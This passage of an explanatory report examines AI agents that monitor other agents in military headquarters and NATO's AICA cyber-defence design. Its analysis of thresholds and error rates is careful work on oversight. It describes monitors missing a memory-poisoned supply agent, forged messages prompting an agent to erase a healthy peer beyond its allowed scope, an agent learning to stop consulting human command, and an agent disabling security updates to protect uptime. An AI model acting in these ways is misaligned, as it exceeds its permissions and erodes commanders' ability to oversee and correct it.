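# Military AI agents that monitor other agents: human reliance and accountability

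## Agents that watch other agents, and what accountability requires

Armed forces are starting to use AI agents for headquarters work such as planning, supply and the defence of computer networks. An agent is software that pursues an assigned goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools without instructions for each step. Agents often work in groups and can act faster than a staff can follow, so engineers have begun to design other agents that observe them, keep them running and report anomalies to people. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the normal record, whatever its cause. The monitoring layer is all the software that observes and maintains the working agents, together with the filters that determine what people see.

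A commander learns most of what they know about the agents' conduct through the monitoring layer. If it raises no alert when an agent goes wrong, someone may later have to explain why nobody stepped in, and it is not obvious who. No published study appears to follow commanders who depend on such a layer in operations, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Official guidance and research papers describe the layer's parts and how it could fail, but contain little about how often it fails in a working headquarters.

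### Agents, monitors and housekeepers

Ordinary software carries out steps that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent works out its steps as it goes. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". In Foster's working definition, an agent has a goal, a way to generate courses of action, a memory that influences its later behaviour, and a set of actions it can take and observations it can make. This definition covers software that has the goal of keeping a brigade's fuel above three days' use and that reads stock reports, forecasts demand and books convoys as needed, but not a language model that answers one question and retains nothing.

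Suppliers use the word more loosely. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared companies' definitions and found that they agree only on autonomy, and differ even on what counts as autonomous. An army that asks for "agentic" software may receive a chatbot, or a system with more freedom to act than it realised.

These agents become part of command and control (C2), the direction of a military force. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as modifying those conditions as the situation evolves. For example, a brigade commander exercises command by ordering a river crossing by dawn, and a staff officer exercises control by sending the bridging company round a flooded road. By the same reasoning, an agent that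 reorders priorities on its own initiative has taken over part of control, even if nobody decided to give it that role.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass work to one another. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a planning agent assigns supply requirements, strike options and intelligence collection to three subagents and merges their answers into courses of action. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes a framework, developed with experts from the Army University, in which specialised agents draft operations orders for training. The Debrief's *DARPA wants to build an army of 100,000 AI agents* covers DICE, a far larger project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

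A monitoring agent observes other agents and reports or acts on behaviour it classifies as abnormal. In a headquarters, it might compare each day's convoy bookings with those of past months and alert the duty staff to any unusual ones. The DICE researchers are to develop a local adaptor for each agent, which will help the agent coordinate with its peers and will also monitor and modify the agent's behaviour. Because the adaptor will do both jobs, a fault in it could disrupt the agent and the check on that agent at the same time.

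A housekeeping agent keeps the other agents running by handling health checks, restarts, updates, credentials, logs and message routing. In a military system, it might restart the supply agent after a power cut and reload that agent's memory. This routine work requires wide permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the organisation loses a record that investigators would want.

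In an invented but plausible case, a brigade headquarters runs a supply agent alongside a monitoring agent and a housekeeping agent. Some weeks ago, an intruder inserted a forged message into the supply agent's incoming traffic, and the agent stored the false fact that one battalion had given a third of its vehicles to another brigade. The supply agent has ordered too little fuel every day since, and the monitoring agent reports nothing unusual. Foster notes that hostile content in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long after the agent encountered it. Richard and colleagues point out that when only the memory changes, the software version stays the same, so current practice does not prompt a new test.

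### From the activity record to the commander

The absence of an alert from the layer is easier to understand after an example in which it raises one. Suppose the supply agent normally orders about 40,000 litres of fuel a day, with a standard deviation of 4,000, but one morning, ahead of an exercise, it orders 55,000.

Monitoring starts with the activity record, the log of what the agent read, decided and did. Developers chose what it contains, and it is incomplete from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the monitoring boundary, so the log may include a convoy request but not what the booking system did with it. Full logs of long reasoning chains are also bulky and repetitive. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging, which requires someone to decide in advance which details are critical.

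The monitoring agent compares the record with a baseline of normal behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) build theirs from a window of past observations that they presume to be normal. Whoever picks the window therefore decides what counts as normal. If the brigade's contractor started the window the week after the forged message, low fuel orders would be the norm. A fixed window causes alarms when agents legitimately learn, while a window that moves forward in time can miss a change that is gradual enough.

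The monitor then computes an anomaly score, a single number for how far the behaviour lies from the baseline. The fuel order is 15,000 litres above average, which gives a score of 3.75 standard deviations. Helm and colleagues score a whole group of agents. They put the same questions to every agent, convert the answers into points in a mathematical space, measure the distances between the points and reduce the group's state at each moment to one value. The fuel score does not show why the order grew, and a group score does not identify the agent that moved it. The monitor's designer chose what to measure, and in the brigade's case included volume but left out destination.

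The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Helm and colleagues set the limits at the baseline average plus or minus *k* standard deviations, where *k* can be chosen freely. With *k* at 3, the brigade's limits are 28,000 and 52,000 litres. The exercise order falls outside them and triggers an alarm, but the corrupted agent's usual order of 34,000 litres falls inside and passes as normal. Setting *k* at 1 would catch the corrupted agent's order, but would also flag roughly a third of ordinary days if orders follow a bell curve. Lowering *k* reduces the miss rate, the share of bad behaviour that the monitor fails to flag, but raises the false alarm rate, the share of normal behaviour that it flags.

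Someone must be accountable for where a monitoring threshold is set, and that may not be the person who has to work with it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a governance proposal for military agents, suggests a dashboard with an alert level for each measure. For example, it would alert when agreement between what the operator meant and how the agent interpreted it falls below 0.7. The commander would set the budget for irreversible actions, but the procurement agency would set the pass mark for that agreement before deployment, so a commander could inherit a limit that someone else chose.

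After the threshold, a filter merges duplicate alerts, ranks the rest and holds back the low-ranked ones. Experts differ on who should apply its rules for what is worth a person's time. Foster expects that the agent itself may need to reason about whether to escalate a matter to a human. The five countries' agencies advise that designers or operators, not the system, decide when a human must approve. Their approach is safer for the brigade, because an agent with a false memory would rely on that memory when deciding whether to escalate.

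Patterns that span several monitors can also be missed at this stage. In a customer-service example from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), each group of agents has its own monitor and baseline. General support agents resolve 84% of inquiries alone against a historical 85%, the account-management agents also stay within their range, and each monitoring team reports normal operations. Nobody correlates the monitoring streams, so a pattern across the whole fleet goes unnoticed. Official advice differs on how to divide monitoring. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, suggests allocating monitoring duties so that they do not overlap, while the five countries' agencies recommend several independent monitors that cross-validate one another. Cross-validation needs some overlap, so a headquarters that removes all of it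 to save effort can no longer check one monitor against another.

The surviving alert is then summarized. Foster argues that this is unavoidable because nobody can read a long decision sequence in full. The interface designer determines what the summary omits. Sahoo's headline figure, for instance, is the lowest of six measures, which guards against a good average hiding a bad component but leaves out the other five. Richard and colleagues warn that the distinction between observation and inference can also be lost. A system that carries its picture of the situation from one watch to the next may pass on its own inferences along with real observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart.

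The watch officer, the person on duty in the operations room, reads "large fuel order, exercise scheduled" and makes a sound decision to close the alert. At the evening briefing, the commander hears that the supply system is normal, although the officer examined only the large order and nobody examined the weeks of small ones.

### Hijacked, broken or merely unusual

An agent behaves maliciously when an enemy has planted or hijacked it. Faulty behaviour comes from error without hostile intent. The five countries' guidance gives the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots because its goal is to maximise a server's uptime. Atypical behaviour is unusual but correct, like the order before the exercise. Staff should isolate a hijacked agent and preserve the evidence, repair a faulty one and leave an atypical one alone. If they confuse the three, they could stop deliveries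 by isolating a healthy supply agent in the middle of an operation, or add a hijacked agent's behaviour to the baseline, so that the monitoring agent treats the attack as normal.

A monitor can easily confuse the causes of unusual behavior because its score measures only how far the behavior is from normal. Richard and colleagues describe a coordination system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. The system may have responded properly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output would be the same in both cases. Hijacking also need not leave the traces of an ordinary break-in. Foster explains that an agent interprets outside text the same way it interprets its instructions, so an attack that arrives as text can redirect the agent without breaking any access rule. An intruder who steals an agent's credentials can act under a trusted name. Healthy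 agents can also come under suspicion. Sahoo describes a failure in which one compromised agent triggers defensive reactions in its healthy peers, and those peers then look anomalous themselves and set off further reactions.

The brigade's supply agent plans sensibly, but from false information, maliciously introduced, that vehicles have been transferred. Its orders are the same as they would be if the transfer were real, so no analysis of the orders alone could distinguish the two cases. Someone could find out by calling the battalion, but nothing prompts anyone to do so.

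### Supervision, and why staffs rely on the layer

An agent must wait for approval from a person in the loop before acting, whereas a person on the loop supervises and can intervene but does not approve each action. Australia's guidance for government agencies allows either, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. A person on the loop depends almost completely on the monitoring layer, because an alert is usually the only reason to intervene. They also need a way to act on the alert. In separate guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent alongside live monitoring and logs.

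Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, says that all of its agent work currently has a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). A governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. But having a "human in the loop" can still mean quite loose supervision. Each machine team checks in with its human team daily, and Eubank also said that an agent can complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent would do about three months of an officer's work between check-ins.

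Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval of each action may be insufficient for control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. One reason, according to Richard and colleagues, is that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit, so a high rate does not prove either. They propose measuring how often operators reject a recommendation and recording why. Both they and Sahoo reject the idea that a system simply has or lacks human control.

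Speed is therefore one reason to rely on automated monitors. Eubank's figure is a commander's remark at a conference, and it concerns agents that do the work, not agents that monitor it. Still, it implies that a reviewer who redid the officer's six months of work would lose all the time saved.

The volume of alerts also makes human oversight difficult. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* argues that autonomous defence agents are necessary because of the number of networked devices on future battlefields and the sophistication of attacks. A NATO research group has described an architecture for such agents in a report from the Army Research Laboratory. If 100,000 agents each raised one alert a month, there would be more than 3,000 alerts a day.

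Experts are also scarce. To check the brigade's supply agent properly, a person needs to understand both fuel planning and how the agent stores and retrieves memories, and few staffs will have many such people. Foster writes that a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail, but not hundreds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which activity overwhelms reviewers "oversight saturation". Reviewers then approve repeated requests without checking them, or develop automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, despite other evidence.

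### What it takes to answer for a failure

Suppose the underfuelled battalion halts short of its objective. Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed, which here means the forged message, the stored falsehood and the choice of *k*. Legal liability concerns who must face punishment or pay compensation. The intruder may be liable, and perhaps the contractor. Command responsibility holds superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished, so it doesn't obviously apply to a fuel shortage in which no subordinate committed a crime. Accountability means having to explain the outcome and answer for it. The brigade commander may owe the division that explanation without having caused the shortage or broken any law.

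The patching agent that deletes logs is a serious problem because explaining a failure requires records. The five countries' agencies advise operators to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete them until a human has reviewed it. Even complete records may not show who or what was at fault. Foster observes that a failure can result from a series of decisions that were each locally reasonable, and that automatic methods for finding the responsible agent and the decisive error remain unreliable.

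Investigators must also trace the agent at fault to a person or organisation, because an agent cannot itself be held accountable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes cases in which investigators identify the agent but cannot trace it to anyone accountable, for example because several agents share credentials. When responsibility can be traced to people, it tends to fall on several. CSIS divides it among the designers who specified an agent's access, the commanders who defined its use and the institutions that established oversight.

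In the brigade, the contractor can say that the baseline met the specification, the procurement agency that the threshold passed its tests, the watch officer that no alert arrived, and the commander that the briefing read "normal". All four may be telling the truth. If it would be unfair to demand more from any of them, there is an accountability gap, in which harm has occurred and nobody can fairly be made to explain it, answer for it or put it right. CSIS and the five countries' agencies want organisations to assign responsibility explicitly. For the supply agent, that would mean naming an owner for the window, the threshold and the filter who has the authority to change these settings and understands them well enough to know when to do so.

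## Design documents: NATO's plan for cyber-defence agents that check each other

A NATO research group, IST-152, planned for battlefields where owners often cannot reach a monitor to correct its settings. The group started work in September 2016, according to *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018). It designed the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), software that would reside on a military vehicle, ship or drone, find enemy malware there and destroy it, mostly without human help. The agents would also warn, question and check each other, so each would monitor its peers while doing its own work.

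The AICA papers are design documents and contain no measurements of how well such agents monitor one another. AICAs fight malware rather than plan supply or operations, so the details may not apply to a headquarters. Both settings share a problem of evidence, however, because people learn what the agents did mainly from the agents themselves.

### Jammed radios and absent experts

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018; revised 2019) gives the fullest account of the design. They assume that malware will get into NATO's tactical networks, and that at least one computer on the vehicle is already infected or suspected to be. Specialists at a distant operations centre cannot help because the enemy is jamming the radios or the unit is keeping silent to avoid detection. The crew, if there is one, has neither the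 time nor the skills to respond. The design lets a remote controller observe, direct and modify the agent, but Kott and colleagues accept that poor communications will often make this impossible.

The same report illustrates the agent's five functions with an example. While a vehicle is in camp for maintenance, an infected maintenance computer passes malware to the system that steers the vehicle.

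- **Sensing and world state identification:** the agent collects data from the vehicle and from itself and compares them with learned patterns. Here it detects a scan for open network ports that nobody had planned.
- **Planning and action selection:** it generates possible responses and ranks them by criteria such as cost, speed and risk.
- **Collaboration and negotiation:** it exchanges information with other agents, a command node or a person. After a warning from its peers, the agent in the radio system blocks changes to the radio's configuration.
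- **Action execution:** it carries out the response, such as isolating the affected systems, and checks the effects.
- **Learning:** it changes its stored knowledge in the light of the result.

At the end of the example, the maintenance team is on hand and can trace the malware to its likely source, because the agent had logged network activity from the moment the technicians connected their computer. Kott and colleagues call it lucky that the vehicle had not yet left camp.

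The design is least complete in its checks on the agents themselves. The report does not specify how an agent raises an alarm, negotiates with its peers or monitors its own security. It includes "self-assurance" among the agent's components, but lists a definition and a theory of self-assurance as unsolved research problems. Detecting odd physical behaviour by the vehicle is not the agent's job, so another system has to do it.

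Stealth makes supervision even harder. Malware that finds the agent will try to destroy it, so the agent disguises its messages as ordinary traffic and may avoid contact with its peers altogether. Kott and colleagues require the agent to report data on request so that a controller can infer whether it is trustworthy, but those data would come from the agent itself. Theron and colleagues also expect groups of agents to behave in ways that nobody can easily predict. They see this as an advantage because it could disturb enemy software, but it could confuse a friendly commander just as easily.

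### Twenty-eight seconds

An appendix to the architecture, "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", follows one agent through a fictional attack. It consists of excerpts from *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*. According to the appendix, the timings only illustrate the flow of time and do not represent the speed of any real hardware or software.

Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23 are friendly agents that each defend one device, such as an Android phone. Red-35 is enemy malware. The command node is a central computer that manages all the friendly agents. The last column of the table is an inference about where evidence might survive and is not part of the scenario.

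| Seconds elapsed | Event | Possible surviving record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Red-35 enters Blue-17's device unnoticed | Network traffic, if Blue-17 stored it |
| 0.20 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity | Blue-17's log |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions | Blue-17's log, and the node's if the message arrived |
| 3.00 | With no answer, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 | Blue-17's log |
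| 5.00 | Both peers receive the request | Blue-19's log |
| 10.00 | Blue-17 stops waiting for its peers | Blue-17's log |
| 12.00 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications | Blue-17's log and its observations of Red-35 |
| 23.00 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives and fails a signature check | The rejected message, if Blue-17 stored it |
| 28.00 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software | Blue-17's log |
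| 28.30 | Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23 with a copy of itself | Blue-17's log and the installation software on Blue-23's device |

Blue-17 waits just under three seconds for the command node to reply. A watch officer could hardly read the request in that time, so even with perfect radio links only an automated node could answer. A real agent might wait longer, and whoever sets the limit also determines whether a person can take part.

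Blue-17 is more cautious with the enemy, Red-35, than with its peer, Blue-23. It has low confidence that Red-35 is malware, so it first isolates the program in a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can observe what the program does. But it destroys Blue-23 five seconds after a failed check. In the text, Blue-23 "may be compromised" when the check fails and "has been compromised" in the next step, although no new evidence has arrived. Blue-17 also doesn't try to reach the command node again, even though a message from Blue-23 has just got through and the jamming may have eased.

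The attack on Blue-23 also breaks a rule in the main report. Kott and colleagues allow an agent to take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. A commander who relied on that rule would not expect the agent on one phone to erase the agent defending another.

### What a failed signature check shows

A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver tests it with a matching key. If the test succeeds, something with access to the sender's secret key signed the message, and nobody has altered the message since.

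Passing an identity test does not show that an agent is working properly. Malware that controls an agent may be able to make it sign false messages without reading the key. The brigade's supply agent, with its false memory about vehicles, would pass the test every day because its identity is genuine.

The signature check could have failed even if Blue-23 was uncompromised. Interference may have damaged the message, the two agents may hold different versions of a key, or the enemy may have sent the message in Blue-23's name without having the key. Malware on Blue-23 might also produce a bad signature, but a competent intruder controlling the agent would try to sign correctly. Damage and forgery are serious possibilities because the enemy in the scenario is contesting the radio links, yet Blue-17 does nothing to rule them out. It could at least have asked Blue-23 to resend the message.

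An enemy who knew how Blue-17 responds could send it a badly signed message in Blue-23's name. Blue-17 would then destroy a healthy defender, and the enemy would not need access to Blue-23. The check also endangers only agents that reply. Blue-17 receives no answer from Blue-19 and takes no action against it.

Blue-17 could itself be the agent at fault, since Red-35 entered the device that Blue-17 defends. In the scenario, the agent is meant to run outside the device's operating system, separated by hardware, to protect it from such malware. In an appendix on trust, however, Kott and colleagues note that the security chip they have in mind measures an agent's software only when the device starts up. The chip could therefore miss malware that altered Blue-17 while it was running. A corrupted Blue-17 might then reject a genuine reply and replace a healthy peer with its own software.

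One safeguard in the scenario's discussion is to require approval from a certain number of nodes before an agent can copy itself to another device. This would keep a single faulty agent from spreading, but it would also block a healthy agent whenever jamming kept the approvals from arriving. Jamming is one of the main reasons for having AICAs.

### What a commander could reconstruct

Suppose the radio links return and a commander asks why Blue-17 destroyed Blue-23. Blue-17's log could show when it sent its requests, what Red-35 did in the honeypot and that a signature failed. The command node could show whether a request arrived, and Blue-19 could confirm that it received one. But the evidence that might settle the question was in Blue-23's log and running memory, and Blue-17 has replaced that agent with a fresh copy. Apart from any files that survive elsewhere on the device, nearly everything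 the commander can examine comes from Blue-17, whose conduct is in question.

The plans for storing records could add to the loss. Agents on small devices would keep compressed records and upload them only after returning to a better network. The scenario also suggests splitting records into fragments and spreading them across many devices, to keep the enemy from reading captured records. If Blue-23 held fragments of other agents' records, overwriting it might destroy those too.

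Blue-17 could have preserved the evidence by quarantining Blue-23 and saving a copy of its memory before overwriting it. The copy would take storage space, which small devices may lack. The scenario mentions quarantine as an option at 28 seconds, but the overwriting follows three tenths of a second later.

Copying also makes the agents more alike. If Blue-17's software contains a flaw, Blue-23's device now has the same flaw, and both agents may fail on the same case. Such correlated failures make the agents less useful as checks on each other.

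### Filtered alerts and unanswered requests

The commander might never think to ask about Blue-23, because the agents would filter their own alerts and pass on only those that matter to current missions. An agent that had just replaced Blue-23 might rank the event low because the problem appeared to be solved, or summarise it as "one infected agent restored". Either way, the staff would not learn that the diagnosis was based on one failed signature.

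Many recipients could not check the alerts they did see. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023), a book that Kott edited, Holder, Chen and colleagues expect the main users to be front-line operators with little or no expertise in cyber security or AI. In another chapter, "Command in AICA-Intensive Operations", Arne Norlander argues that minor events and decisions can have serious and irreversible consequences for a whole operation, so commanders need a very good understanding of the situation. A filter that withholds events because they look minor could deprive them of that understanding.

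Norlander also applies the principle of requisite variety, under which an organisation's internal workings must match the turmoil around it. A staff that receives only a few standard alerts about a fast and varied fight would struggle to match that turmoil.

Agents might also stop asking people for instructions. Kott and colleagues warn that it would be undesirable for Blue-17 to learn that requests to the command node are generally fruitless. Their chapter on learning suggests how this could happen. In one approach, an agent stores past episodes, each a sequence of actions and observations with a value for the final result. In their example, an agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and needs a result worth at least 0.75. It finds an episode that began with the same two actions, continued with 06 and 52, and ended with a value of 0.83, so it adopts 06 and 52 as its plan.

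Suppose, with invented figures, that episodes in which the agent sends a request to the command node end at 0.70, because the wait gives malware time to spread, and episodes without a request end at 0.80. With the same threshold of 0.75, the agent would always choose a plan without a request, though nobody had told it to bypass the chain of command. It might keep doing so after the jamming ended, because without sending a request it could not detect that the node had started to respond.

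Designers could prevent this with a fixed rule that the agent must ask, whatever it has learned. But asking does not guarantee human control. In another example from Kott and colleagues, an agent asks the command node whether to delete a suspicious application. If an authenticated order arrives, the agent checks that it can carry it out and then does so, but if nothing arrives, it decides for itself.

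### Kott's case against intervening mid-action

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, argues that a person who intervened while an agent was fighting malware would probably do more harm than good. He compares this to the owner of a self-driving car taking the controls when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The owner has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert and less capable than the automatic system, so the owner should not intervene. Cyber defence is even less suited to people, because cars were designed for human drivers but little in computer networks was designed for human defenders. There is also too much information for a person to process and too little time to respond.

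In Kott's view, people should influence the agent at other times. Before deployment, designers choose its goals, decision rules and training data, and testers assess its behaviour. Afterwards, supervisors observe it and can change its goals, criteria and constraints, or give it more training examples, while it continues to run. Trust grows gradually as users see the agent do the right things for the right reasons. Designers can help by having the agent report what it is doing, how it decided and which information it used.

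Adjusting the agent afterwards is the weaker half of this plan. A passenger can see the pedestrian, but a supervisor would know about Blue-23 mostly from Blue-17. Blue-17 would report a failed signature and a replaced peer whether malware had infected Blue-23 or the enemy had forged the message and Blue-23 was healthy. A supervisor who counted the case as a success could then train the agent to repeat a mistake. The scenario already includes a proposal to reward Blue-17 for its success against Red-35 through reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn rewards.

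Kott requires the agent to be trustworthy, meaning that it will not deceive friendly agents or operators. This requirement does not help when an agent accurately reports a conclusion that is wrong. An independent record, such as a copy of Blue-23's memory or the command node's own capture of the traffic, would help more.

Kott's argument is stronger on preparation. Testers know which agents they have infected, so they can compare Blue-17's verdicts with the truth. But they can test only the attacks they think of, and the agent keeps learning. Kott and colleagues point out that training changes what an agent knows, and they call for new ways to certify it. Learning in the field would raise the same problem.

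Kott does not rule out human help entirely. He wants a clear protocol for handing responsibility from the agent to a remote centre and back, and accepts that in exceptional cases safety may require the agent to contact a human controller. In the risk chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, Ligo, Kott and colleagues say the driver in the car argument should stay out of the way as long as the vehicle's probability of error is sufficiently low. Nobody knows that probability for Blue-17. They concede that it is not entirely clear when people should override an agent, if at all.

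The case for letting the agent act without a person also depends on what it is about to do. Cutting off Red-35 quickly may prevent damage, and a person can restore the connection if the agent was wrong. Destroying Blue-23 is harder to undo. Blue-17 could have ignored Blue-23's messages and blocked its access to the network, then left any erasure to a person once the links returned. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends setting thresholds for authorisation. One threshold could fall between containing a suspect agent and erasing it.

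### Separate agents to monitor the defenders

In the risk chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, Ligo and colleagues also suggest another layer of monitoring. Separate agents, trained by reinforcement learning, could observe the defenders' courses of action, estimate the risk, and then either change what the defenders do or repair the damage. In the Blue-17 scenario, such an agent might have delayed the overwriting or tested Blue-23's message a second time.

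A monitoring agent that only reads Blue-17's log adds little, because it would repeat Blue-17's errors. It needs its own access to the message and to Blue-23. Running it on Blue-17's device may expose it to the same malware, while running it on a third device requires a working link. Wherever it runs, someone must also check the monitoring agent.

Training it would also be difficult, because it would need labelled data, meaning records in which people have marked which of an agent's actions did harm. Ligo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, such data are "probably non-existent". Better record-keeping would be a first step, because nobody can label the destruction of Blue-23 as right or wrong if the overwriting has removed the evidence.

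The design documents also discuss simulation, which can include attacks that have never happened. But a simple simulation may not resemble the real system, and a detailed one may be too slow to use during an attack. A wrong estimate could also make people overconfident in the agent's chosen action.

Another option is to impose fixed rules that override what an agent has learned. For example, if an agent has learned to shut down an oil pipeline after unauthorised access, a rule could cancel the shutdown on a cold day when a community needs the pipeline for heating. Rules do not need labelled data, but someone has to foresee each situation that needs one.

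In the same book, Beling, Sherburne and Horowitz describe sentinels, which are dedicated hardware and software that monitor a system's critical functions and can trigger a switch to a backup. A sentinel measures performance directly, so it does not depend on a defending agent's explanation. It could detect that a phone had stopped transmitting after Blue-17 intervened, but it could not determine whether the intervention against Blue-23 was justified.

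### What engineers have built

An international working group spent 2021 building a first prototype, AICAproto21, from open-source components in containers, which are packages that hold a program and what it needs to run. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the prototype showed an agent could respond to "an indicated attack" with a defensive action.

According to the summary of their chapter in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, the builders covered a limited range of scenarios because they concentrated on the framework. They left knowledge representation and automated reasoning for later, and warned that running several containers at once could burden low-power machines such as drones. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the basic parts can work together, but not that one agent can reliably judge another. A NATO exercise in 2022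 also included a trial of an AICA prototype.

CSET described the agents of its time as limited in how complex an environment they could observe and what actions they could take, with substantial room for growth. Kott and colleagues had expected development to take about eight or nine years. Their roadmap starts with planning and carrying out responses, then moves to learning and conflicting goals, and ends with collaboration between agents, interaction with people and trustworthiness. If an army fielded agents before that final phase, it would have software that could destroy programs on the army's own computers, and engineers would not yet have worked out how people should supervise it.

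## Theory: what a monitor's alarm proves and what its silence proves

What a supervisor can conclude from an alarm depends on the monitor's error rates and on how often agents go wrong. Probability theory gives the exact relation, and researchers who built simulated military teams have proved related results about agents that monitor each other. These results also apply in a real headquarters if their assumptions hold there. They do not provide the error rates of a real monitoring layer, so all the rates in the calculations below are invented.

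### A hundred alarms for one attack

Suppose a force's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish, and one of those runs is malicious. The monitor has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it flags 0.95 malicious runs and about 100 of the 9,999 normal ones, which makes about 101 alarms. Bayes' rule gives the probability that any one of them is real:

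P(malicious | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

Although the monitor catches 95% of attacks, under 1% of its alarms are real. An alarm is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance that a run is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. But an officer who closed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time, and people tend to start dismissing alarms this way when false ones are frequent.

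Examining the alarms at 15 minutes each takes about 25 staff hours a day, or three people's full shifts. If the staff have time for only 20 alarms and the filter ranks them no better than chance, there is a 19% chance that the monitor flags the malicious run and someone also examines it. The monitoring layer as a whole therefore misses 81% of attacks, even though the monitor itself misses only 5%.

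Raising the threshold leaves fewer alarms to review, but the monitor misses many more malicious runs. If the scores of normal and malicious runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to make half the alarms real makes the monitor miss about 46% of malicious runs. A commander also rarely knows the true rate of attacks. If there is one a month instead of one a day, the monitor at its original threshold raises more than 3,000 false alarms for each attack it catches.

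### What silence proves

When the monitor raises no alarm about a run, the chance that the run is malicious falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. But the monitor misses one in twenty malicious runs. If there is one malicious run a day, it misses about 18 a year, and nothing distinguishes them from the other runs that raised no alarm.

A monitor's repeated silence about the same agent is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent is working properly. The brigade's supply agent has a false memory about vehicles but stays within the monitor's limits every day. Because the monitor misses the fault for the same reason each time, twenty days without an alarm don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

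A monitor that flags 1% of 10,000 normal runs a day should raise about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10. If it raised fewer than 70, or none at all, the most likely explanation would be a broken monitor, a lost connection or a sudden change in the agents' work. The staff can check for this by counting alarms, but a commander who sees only what the filter lets through cannot, because "no alerts" looks the same whether the agents are working normally, the monitor missed something, the filter held an alert back or the monitor stopped overnight.

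### What a second monitor adds

Suppose the headquarters buys a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two miss runs independently, both miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of malicious runs. If they share a model, data or software, they will tend to miss the same ones. For two monitors that each miss a share *p* of malicious runs, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, the share that both miss is

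p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that two independent monitors both miss a malicious run, and the second is the increase due to correlation between their misses. With *p* at 0.05 and *ρ* at 0.5, both monitors miss about 2.6% of malicious runs, about ten times the rate for independent monitors. At one malicious run a day, a single monitor misses one every 20 days on average, two independent monitors both miss one every 400 days, and two correlated monitors both miss one every 38 days.

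Much also depends on whether one monitor can raise an alarm alone or both must agree. The table uses the same correlation for false alarms and misses.

| Arrangement | Malicious runs missed | Alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 101 | 0.9% | 25 |
| Either may raise an alarm, independent | 0.25% | 200 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Either may raise an alarm, correlation 0.5 | 2.6% | 150 | 0.6% | 38 |
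| Both must agree, independent | 9.75% | 2 | 47% | 0.5 |
| Both must agree, correlation 0.5 | 7.4% | 51 | 1.8% | 13 |

Diversity therefore has a drawback under either rule. When either monitor can raise an alarm, independent monitors catch far more attacks than similar ones, but they raise different false alarms, and the staff have to examine them all. When both must agree, diversity removes nearly all the false alarms but slightly raises the miss rate. A headquarters could combine the rules by calling an officer at once when both monitors raise an alarm and examining single alarms as time allows. It would still have to pay for separate software and data, and for people who understand both systems.

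Independent monitors are also hard to obtain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that two products from different suppliers will miss different things, although the figure is not the *ρ* in the formula. The same report recommends hiding agents' answers from each other until each has given its own, because language models tend to move towards an apparent consensus. Two monitors that exchange opinions first may provide little more evidence than one.

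### When the baseline moves

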